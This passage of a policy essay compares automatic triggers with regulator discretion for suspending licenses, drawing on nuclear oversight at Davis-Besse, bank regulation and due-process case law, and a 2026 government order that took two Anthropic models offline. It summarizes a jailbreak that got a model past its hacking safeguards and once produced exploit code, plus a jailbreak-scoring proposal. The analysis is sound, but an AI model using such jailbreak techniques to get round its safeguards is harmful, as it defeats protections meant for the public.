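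In April 2000 the NRC replaced the old grades with the Reactor Oversight Process. Plants report 15 numerical indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors rate each problem they find by how much it raises the risk of an accident. Each result is green, white, yellow or red, with red the worst, and together they determine what the NRC does:

| Results | NRC's response |
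|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections |
| One white, or two in different areas of safety | A follow-up inspection |
| Two whites in one area, any three whites, or one yellow | A broader inspection |
| One red, several yellows, or problems in one area that last five quarters | The most intensive inspection, and possibly an order to shut down |
| "Overall unacceptable performance" | An order to change, suspend or revoke the license |

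The color system makes extra inspections nearly automatic, although officials can depart from the table in rare cases with the approval of the agency's top manager. Suspending a license still depends on judgment, because someone has to decide whether a plant's overall performance is unacceptable.

In the first five full years, 79 of the 103 plants received extra oversight at some point, so the new system did lead the NRC to act. About 97% of more than 4,000 inspection findings were green, and fewer than 1% of the indicator reports fell outside the acceptable range. These results could mean that the plants were very safe or that the thresholds, which the NRC set together with the industry, were too easy to meet.

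The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, considers the new system better than the old one. But it also complained (2011) that some reactors stayed in the worse categories for too long, so an automatic inspection can find a problem without getting anyone to fix it.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about a third of an inch thick and never meant to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for 2 to 13 more months before the lid failed.

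GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that Davis-Besse had received only green results under the new system. The NRC's limit on unexplained leaks was one gallon a minute. The plant's total unexplained leakage was no more than a quarter of a gallon a minute, and the leak that caused the hole was probably about a fortieth of a gallon.

People at the plant had much better warnings than the indicators gave. Boric acid clogged the air monitors hundreds of times, and a company official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-colored deposits on the lid. The inspectors didn't understand what the signs meant. The new system also discouraged them from reporting the signs, because it kept minor problems out of inspection reports, and plants with good grades got less attention. GAO's account suggests that thresholds can make the people who work with them less observant.

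The NRC also had a chance to use its discretion to shut the plant down. After other plants found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube, it asked the 12 plants at highest risk in August 2001 to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Ten did the inspections or agreed to shut down in time, and the NRC gave an eleventh a short extension. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its planned refueling at the end of March 2002, although all six other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer had found cracks.

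The NRC's Inspector General (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, traced what happened next:

1. On November 16, the head of the NRC's reactor office sent up a draft order to shut the plant by December 31. It said that he could not otherwise be sure of protecting the public.
2. On November 21, the NRC's top manager told the commissioners that the agency intended to issue the order.
3. On November 27, an NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked whether the company could offer anything to avoid it. The company sent a list that afternoon.
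4. On November 28, NRC staff voted on the company's offer, which included shutting down on February 16 and running the reactor slightly cooler. Three people still wanted to issue the order.
5. A manager then called another vote on a narrower question, whether a tube was likely to break loose before February 16. Everyone agreed that it wasn't, and the NRC dropped the order.

The Inspector General found that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Reducing unnecessary burdens on the industry was one of the NRC's official goals. The staff also seemed to want absolute proof of a leak, although the law let them act if they merely lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine tubes were leaking, and any leak would have required a shutdown. GAO called the situation a "Catch-22",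 because nobody could prove that a tube leaked without shutting down the reactor to look.

FirstEnergy's president had told the head of the reactor office that the plant would shut down before December 31 if the NRC's staff were still not convinced it was safe. Some officials worried about defending an order in court, but that assurance made the worry unnecessary.

The deadline became an excuse for delay. The NRC had chosen December 31 because it gave plants time to arrange inspections, and commissioners' aides asked why January 5 would be any more dangerous. They could have asked the same about any date. A binding rule would have made the question irrelevant, just as mandatory retirement at 60 applied to pilots even if they were no less safe than the day before.

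The commissioners rejected four of the Inspector General's five findings and accepted only part of the other. The NRC's chairman wrote in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the staff had put safety first and had correctly predicted the extent of the cracking. He added that it was unfair to judge the decision by the hole, because nobody at the agency had known about it.

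Meserve has a point that the staff correctly answered the specific question they asked about the cracks. But the case for a shutdown was that nobody knew the condition of the lid, and answering a narrower question could not settle that. GAO also found that the NRC's risk estimate, though too low, still exceeded the level the agency normally accepts. The agency had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, and it took a year to write down its reasons for letting this one run.

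As of 2004, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in the agency's 28-year history, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in 1987. That record alone doesn't prove that the NRC held back when it should have acted, because the threat of an order often makes one unnecessary, as it did at most of the 12 plants.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. The two-year shutdown cost the company about $640 million, which gave other plant owners a much stronger reason to inspect their reactors than the fine did.

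### Forbearance and capture

Forbearance can come from caution, overwork or a mistake. Regulatory capture is a more specific charge, that the industry influences the regulator's decisions to serve its own interests.

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule can bring large gains to a few companies while costing each member of the public too little for them to organize against it. Stigler therefore expected industries to obtain the regulation they wanted, much as they buy other things. He tested this on the truck weight limits that US states set in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads mainly on short routes, and states where railroads carried goods shorter distances tended to set lower limits. These limits were numerical rules, so the theory covered rules as well as discretion from the beginning.

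In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that people were too quick to see capture. They wanted critics to show what the public interest required, that policy had moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry had deliberately worked for the change. They also distinguished strong capture, which makes regulation worse than none, from weak capture, which leaves it doing some good.

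By that standard, Davis-Besse is an uncertain case. FirstEnergy pressed for the delay, and the Inspector General thought the company's costs mattered a great deal. But the staff's second vote was unanimous, and honest engineers might have voted the same way, rightly or wrongly. Silicon Valley Bank is a better example, and it concerns how the rules were written. Its chief executive asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold for stricter oversight, and Congress did so in 2018. KQED (2023) reports that the Federal Reserve, in its review, partly blamed the bank's failure on less assertive supervision and on 2019 rule changes that left only the largest banks under strict oversight. But many smaller banks wanted the same changes, and some supporters sincerely thought the old threshold was too low.

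Research on capture in AI is newer and relies mostly on experts' accounts. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews don't show how often these methods succeed, but most of them work before a regulator has a case to decide, so automatic suspension would do little to stop them.

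### Whether triggers keep the industry out

Companies can lobby the people who choose a trigger's threshold, although supporters of triggers sometimes argue that a fixed number is immune to lobbying. The Bank Board lowered its capital minimum when thrifts could no longer meet it, and accounting rules kept Silicon Valley Bank's losses out of its capital ratio. An AI developer could press for a higher threshold or an easier test, or draft the bill itself, as Anthropic has done.

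Companies can also influence whoever measures the result. A changed date kept IndyMac in the top capital category without an amended regulation or a signed waiver. An AI developer might similarly persuade an evaluator to exclude a bad test run as a technical error.

A bank has a harder time getting a private favor through a general rule than through a supervisor's discretion. A bank that wants a lower capital minimum has to get it for every bank, in a public process that its critics can join, while a bank that wants its own supervisor to wait can ask in a meeting. The prompt corrective action law also makes favors risky for the officials who grant them, because it requires written determinations, agreement from a second agency, and reports on expensive failures. These requirements limit capture at least as much as the capital ratios do, and legislators could attach them to a discretionary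 power too.

The advantage of general rules is smaller in AI because the industry has so few companies. If only five developers would face a trigger, a rule written for all of them can fit each one's products nearly as well as a private exemption would. Rivals who might object to a rule that helps only one company have no reason to object to a high threshold that suits them all.

### How far the comparison goes

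Closing a bank is unusually easy to plan for. The FDIC typically takes over a failed bank on a Friday and sells it to a healthy one, and most customers can use their accounts on Monday. The FDIC closed 157 banks in 2010. Suspending a frontier AI license has no obvious equivalent to this process, because moving a dangerous model to another company would not make it safe. An AI regulator would therefore feel more pressure to wait than a bank regulator.

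Large banks are a closer comparison, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. When the US government rescued Citigroup in November 2008, with new capital and guarantees on about $300 billion of assets, the bank was still officially well capitalized. Under prompt corrective action, regulators have mostly closed banks that the economy could do without. If the same happened in AI, a law might look strict because it suspended several small developers, even though the largest ones kept running.

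Bank regulators had thousands of past failures to teach them how capital relates to risk, and they still chose an indicator that reacts too late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about a hundred reactors, inspectors stationed at every plant, and warnings about acid corrosion going back to at least 1979. An AI regulator would have almost no comparable history. Evaluators working inside AI companies would probably help, but the inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were also on site, and they still needed to know which odd results mattered.

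A government that buys AI has its own reason not to suspend it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to suspend models to the Commerce Department. A Commerce Secretary who suspended one of these companies' models could disrupt the work of colleagues elsewhere in government, who would probably object. The department's other work also includes promoting American business. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided those jobs in 1974 and created the NRC.

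A government may still restrict a supplier it depends on, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Legislators could remove one reason to delay a suspension by letting agencies keep using the suspended model under close supervision. But the government would then find it harder to persuade everyone else that the model was too dangerous to use.

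## Predictability, speed and the right to a hearing

The restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the closest thing so far to suspending a frontier AI license. Anthropic had no license to suspend, but the Commerce Department told the company that it now needed one, and Anthropic took both models offline within hours. No statute specified when the department should do this, so the episode shows what a suspension looks like when officials have discretion with very few limits.

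### Two models offline in a day

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable and Mythos. It released Fable to the public with safeguards meant to block requests for help with hacking. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

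The fullest accounts of what followed are *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). Both rely heavily on anonymous sources. Times are Eastern.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, then tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
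| June 12, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets listed organizations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable |

The directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a license for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had to apply before sending either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (quoted in News Times, 2026). According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, his legal grounds were a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia and a provision of the Export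 Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The directive therefore covered foreign customers living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company switched the models off for everybody. Even a passport check at login might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, where the developer never sees the person asking.

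Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he noted that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A customer who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not the model. The essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the department had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can train a copy on enough of the model's answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

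### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries getting hold of the models, Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

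David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's side the next day in a post summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then acted "reluctantly". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the model or pause access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports a blunter version of the accusation.

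Officials had other worries. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told it that the list had grown by about 50. The administration suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their conversations.

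Anthropic replied that the jailbreak hardly mattered. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

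Sacks and Anthropic were partly talking about different things. Sacks was worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was describing what this jailbreak had unlocked. Even if this jailbreak was harmless, it could have been a sign that a worse one was coming, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

On the narrower question, Anthropic has the better evidence, because it named the models it tested and anyone with access to them could repeat the work. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026), but the government has not published that evaluation.

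That secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out a worse motive. Anthropic and the administration had been fighting since early 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. Sacks insisted that the two disputes were unrelated, and an official told Axios that no other company's model was as capable as Mythos. Both statements may be true, but if the department had written down its threshold beforehand, it could have pointed to it in response to suspicions about its motive.

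### The terms of return

The department lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26 it let organizations on an approved list use Mythos, while Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the conditions in the letter that withdrew the license requirement. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the requirement if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

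Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. So if the company was right about the jailbreak, its customers lost Fable for over two weeks and got back a slightly worse product, with very little gain in safety.

It is unclear whether the classifier was what satisfied the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that neither side identified the change that made the difference, so another developer in the same position would not know what to offer. Anthropic can't predict its own position much better, because the phrase "should circumstances change" could cover a new jailbreak, a new intelligence report or a new Commerce Secretary.

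### Whether a trigger would have fired

The triggers discussed so far would have given very different results.

| Trigger | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations in training | Possibly, before release |
| One success on AISI's 32-step hacking test, safeguards off | Almost certainly, before release |
| The same test, safeguards on | Probably not |
| A listed incident under the AI Kill Switch Act | No, on the public evidence |
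| A third serious incident in twelve months | Probably not because of the jailbreak |
| Any jailbreak at all | Yes, and on every other leading model too |
| Refusing an official request to fix or withdraw a model | Yes, if Sacks's account is right |

The second row is the most important. An earlier version of Mythos had passed that test in April, and Anthropic said at launch that Fable was more capable than any model it had made generally available. A capability trigger would therefore have kept Fable off the market on June 9, before anyone relied on it, and Amazon's report would have been irrelevant. Whether that would have been the right result depends on how much weight Fable's safeguards deserve. Anthropic says that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. A trigger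 that took no account of safeguards would treat a well-guarded model the same as an unguarded one.

The last row fits the government's complaint best. A law could suspend any developer that fails to fix a reported flaw or withdraw the model by a deadline, and a clerk could apply it. But the trigger would be fair only if the request that starts the clock is fair. Anthropic had 90 minutes and no written account of the threat, and building the new classifier took about two weeks. A better version would require officials to describe the flaw in writing and give the developer perhaps two days to fix it or show that it was minor. It would also need a way to decide which flaws are serious enough to justify suspension.

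No such standard existed in June. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **capability gain**, or how far it takes the user beyond what other tools already offer
- **breadth**, or how many kinds of attack it helps with
- **ease of weaponization**, or how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- **discoverability**, or how easily someone could obtain it

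The published outline doesn't explain how to combine the scores, and a trigger would depend heavily on the method. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 10. In an invented example, a trivial jailbreak like the one Anthropic describes might score 1, 2, 9 and 8, because it does little but anyone could use it. A jailbreak that unlocks nearly everything, but takes an expert weeks to find and use, might score 10, 9, 2 and 1. The averages are 5.0 and 5.5, so a threshold low enough to include the second would come very close to including the first. Multiplying the capability gain by the average of the other three scores gives about 6 and 40, a much wider gap. A legislator who wanted an automatic trigger would have to choose both the formula and the threshold, starting from a draft written by the companies the trigger would bind.

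Based on what is publicly known, the jailbreak alone did not justify an 18-day shutdown, since an attacker could get the same help from at least eight other models. But on June 12, the developer wouldn't pause, and officials had an alarming report from a credible source and couldn't yet know that weaker models would reproduce the result. Taking Fable offline for two or three days while government testers checked the report would have been a reasonable precaution. Keeping it offline longer required a stronger justification, which officials never gave.

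### What a developer can foresee

The directive surprised Anthropic, even though the company had done much of what a cautious developer would do. It had told the government about the release several times in advance, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody objected. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved it, in which case the approval lasted three days.

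Other developers learned that the same thing could happen to them, but not when. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty for the AI and cloud computing industries, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. An official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first. This sets a capability threshold without a test or a number, so each company has to guess whether its next model meets it.

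The guesswork did influence companies. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in late June because the government asked it to, according to Thomas and colleagues. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the supposedly voluntary testing program. A vague threat can make developers more careful than a precise one, because they have no known threshold to stop just short of or to rush a release ahead of.

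Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned, in Nolan's report, that the same threat might lead developers to share less with the government. That would be a serious loss, because a regulator with discretion depends heavily on what developers and their partners choose to report.

Customers also need to plan. A British member of Parliament said UK hospitals had been using Fable when it went offline. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might call such a model and prepare a replacement. A published threshold would give customers some warning too, because they could see a model approaching it.

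Officials could make the system more predictable and still decide each case themselves. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the department could publish guidance on the threat, how to resolve it, and whether other models were likely to have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring written findings and barring officials from using routes such as export law.

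Published criteria help only if they specify how severe a danger must be. Days before the directive, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) observes that the June action arguably met these terms, because the concern was hacking and the assessment came from Amazon. Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which was missing. But the list of four risks alone would not have protected his company, because an official could still decide that a minor jailbreak was enough to make a risk "unacceptable".

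### When the government may suspend first

The June directive was fast largely because the law let officials skip nearly every step that would have slowed them. Kessler said an "is informed" letter needs no formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review their actions.

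A licensing law probably couldn't rely on such broad exemptions for every suspension. The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, and courts treat a license that someone already holds as something close to property. Due process usually means notice and some kind of hearing before the loss. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court listed what judges should weigh when deciding how much process is enough:

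- how much the decision matters to the person affected
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra steps would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those steps

Four Supreme Court cases from the 1970s apply this kind of reasoning to people who lost a license under a fixed trigger before anyone heard their side.

In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had to give an uninsured driver some chance to contest fault before suspending his license. Paul Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities. In 1968 a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Because Bell had no insurance, state law required him to deposit that sum or lose his license, and officials refused to hear evidence that the accident wasn't his fault. The Court reasoned that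 fault was relevant to the suspension because Georgia's law let drivers keep their licenses if they turned out not to be liable.

Illinois did better with a points system. The statute let the Secretary of State revoke the license of a driver whose record showed a lack of care or disrespect for the law. The Secretary turned this vague standard into a rule by assigning points to each traffic conviction and revoking a license once a driver had enough. A truck driver named Love lost his license this way and argued that he should have had a hearing first. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977) the Court disagreed. Love had already had the chance to fight each conviction in court, and he didn't deny any of them. He mainly wanted to ask for leniency. The Court approved of the Secretary's use of objective rules, which gave drivers clearer notice and treated similar drivers alike. It also worried that if a hearing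 automatically delayed every suspension, drivers would request one whether or not they had a case.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is the closest of the four to a capability test. John Barchi trained harness horses in New York, and one of them tested positive for a stimulant after a race. State rules presumed that the trainer was responsible unless he showed otherwise, and officials suspended him for 15 days. Barchi said he was innocent and passed a lie detector test. The Court held that the drug test and the presumption were enough to suspend him without a hearing first. But New York still lost because it didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. The racing board could take up to 30 days after a hearing to decide, by which time Barchi would have served the whole suspension.

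*Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that automatically suspended the license of any driver who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. Donald Montrym refused, changed his mind about 20 minutes later after speaking to a lawyer, and was told it was too late. A court dismissed the criminal charge, but he still faced a 90-day suspension. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. A police officer could hardly be mistaken about whether a driver had refused, and Montrym could have had a hearing the same day he handed in his license. The majority thought the automatic suspension was essential to the law, because drivers who could delay it by demanding a hearing would have a good reason to refuse the test.

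| Case | What triggered the suspension | Could the state suspend first? | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bell* | An accident involving an uninsured driver | No, not without considering fault | Suspension after any incident, even one the developer didn't cause |
| *Dixon* | Points for traffic convictions | Yes | A count of violations that the developer could already contest |
| *Barchi* | A positive drug test | Yes, with a prompt hearing afterwards | A score above a capability threshold |
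| *Mackey* | Refusing a breath test | Yes, with a same-day hearing available | Refusing to let evaluators test a model |

### Why an objective trigger helps

The cases fit a fairly simple calculation, although judges don't do the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of suspensions that a prior hearing would reveal as mistakes, *L* the loss from a mistaken suspension until a later hearing corrects it, and *D* the expected harm to the public from leaving a model in service while everyone prepares for the hearing. Ignoring the cost of the hearing itself, it is worth holding one first if:

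*p* × *L* > *D*

Suppose *L* is $1 billion and *D* is $100 million, so the break-even value of *p* is 10%. If the law suspends developers that turn evaluators away, there is little to dispute, and a hearing might reveal a mistake in only 2% of cases. Waiting for the hearing would save an average of $20 million in mistaken suspensions and cost $100 million in added danger. If the law suspends models that an official considers unacceptably dangerous, a hearing might reveal a mistake in 25% of cases. Waiting would then save an average of $250 million, so the government should hold the hearing first. The government therefore has a stronger legal claim to act immediately when the trigger leaves little to dispute.

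If the danger, *D*, is more than $1 billion, suspending first comes out better even when every suspension is a mistake that a hearing would have caught. That makes no sense, because *D* already assumes a real chance of harm. Officials who exaggerate *D* can therefore justify any suspension, which is a reason to insist on a quick hearing afterwards.

Courts allow immediate action in emergencies without a fixed trigger. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten, and the owner could sue later. A regulator with discretion can therefore suspend a license before a hearing, but it has to show an emergency. An objective trigger can support immediate suspension without an emergency, as it did for Love after his latest speeding conviction.

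*Bell* shows that an objective trigger doesn't always remove the need for a prior hearing. Nobody disputed that Bell had been in an accident without insurance. Georgia lost because it treated fault as relevant but refused to consider it before suspension. An AI law could have the same flaw if it suspended any model above a test score and let the developer present evidence of safety only afterward, to get the license back. A rebuttable trigger, with a couple of weeks for the developer to respond before the suspension starts, would probably avoid the problem. A law that made the score itself the ground for suspension, whatever the safeguards, might also avoid it, but would suspend more safe models.

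### Applying the cases to AI

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this law to AI licenses. Mark and Scher read *Bell* as a warning that a court may require the government to hold a hearing on the developer's level of fault before ending its license. A hearing afterwards would be enough only if the government's need to act were so great that waiting would be too burdensome. They think an imminent danger to the public would meet this test and that courts would probably agree, since courts have already allowed later hearings in cases of spoiled food and tax collection.

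That conclusion is plausible, but it covers only emergencies. In *Dixon*, the Court said that objective rules can justify acting before a hearing even without an emergency. This is probably the most useful point in these cases for someone choosing between triggers and discretion, but Mark and Scher don't develop it, and they mention *Mackey* in a footnote.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Barchi lost 15 days' work and Montrym 90 days' driving, while a developer could lose billions of dollars and its customers could lose a service they rely on. Judges would weigh those losses under the first part of the *Mathews* test and would also ask how reliable the trigger is. Breath tests and horse drug tests are routine chemistry, whereas a capability score can change when someone gives the model a better tool.

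Mark and Scher also recommend that licenses lapse unless the government renews them, so that developers can't claim an indefinite right. They rely on a 1972 case in which a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university let the contract end. But under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a federal license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license remains in force until the agency makes a final decision. A regulator therefore couldn't shut down a model by delaying its decision. Congress would have to write an exception for AI licenses, and would certainly need one for chips that stop when their digital key expires.

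Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, Section 558(c) also usually requires it to tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct might justify the action, and to give the holder an opportunity to comply. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was willful, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

The willfulness exception suits triggers for misconduct, because a developer that turns inspectors away does so deliberately. But a developer may cross a capability threshold without meaning to. The regulator would then have to justify the suspension on public safety grounds, and the developer would argue that it should have had time to add safeguards first. Congress could settle this by stating in the licensing law that crossing the threshold suspends the license at once. It could also require a hearing within a few days, as *Barchi*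 suggests it should.

None of these protections helped Anthropic in June. Section 558(c) protects existing license holders, and Anthropic did not hold a license. Even if it had, the exemption for export controls would have removed the protection. The government spoke with the company by phone before issuing the directive and negotiated with it afterwards, but no neutral person decided who was right.

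Equal treatment is another constitutional argument for rules. In a 2000 case, an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner in return for a water connection, but asked others for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue because she claimed that the village had singled her out for no rational reason. Mark and Scher think that an AI developer would rarely win such a case, but they advise regulators to document why they treat one company differently. A trigger that applies to every developer makes the claim much harder to bring.

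The second argument comes from the First Amendment. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as speech. If it does, Mark and Scher expect that a licensing scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The June directive fell short on almost all of these. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", partly for this reason. A developer would have far fewer grounds to challenge a suspension under a published threshold.

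### What drunk driving laws suggest about speed

The driver's license cases show that states may suspend a license before a hearing, but not whether doing so works. Alexander Wagenaar and Mildred Maldonado-Molina studied this in a 2007 paper on license suspension for drunk driving. Some US state laws took away a driver's license through an administrative process soon after an arrest if the driver failed or refused a breath test. Others did so only after a court conviction, which could take months.

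Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina compared monthly data on fatal crashes in 46 states from 1976 to 2002, before and after each state changed its license suspension law. Immediate suspension reduced drinking drivers' involvement in fatal crashes by about 5%, which they estimated saved at least 800 lives a year. The benefit extended beyond drivers who had drunk only a little. Suspension after conviction had no discernible effect.

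This is good evidence that a quick penalty can deter people when a slow one doesn't. The study covers a long period and many states, which changed their laws at different times, so a single national trend is unlikely to explain the result. However, states weren't assigned their laws at random, and some tightened other drunk driving rules in the same years.

The drunk-driving study is weaker evidence for automatic triggers, because it compares fast suspensions with slow ones, not rules with discretion. Suspensions after conviction can be just as mandatory, yet they didn't help. Immediate suspension also depends on a police officer deciding whom to stop. If speed is what matters, a regulator that reliably acted within a day could get the same benefit. But a fixed trigger may be the easiest way to act fast, since an officer with a breath test result has little left to decide.

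AI developers also differ from drivers in ways that probably reduce the effect. Millions of people drive, and many know someone who has lost a license, so the threat feels real. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so years might pass between suspensions. Driving drunk is a choice, so the comparison fits misconduct, such as hiding an incident or refusing a test, better than it fits abilities that appear unexpectedly in a model.

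Shutting down an AI model can also affect many more people than suspending a driver's license. Losing a license mostly inconveniences the driver and his family, and many states issue a temporary permit so that he can get to work and ask for a hearing. When Anthropic switched off Fable, it cut off a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, including hospitals that had no similar temporary permit.
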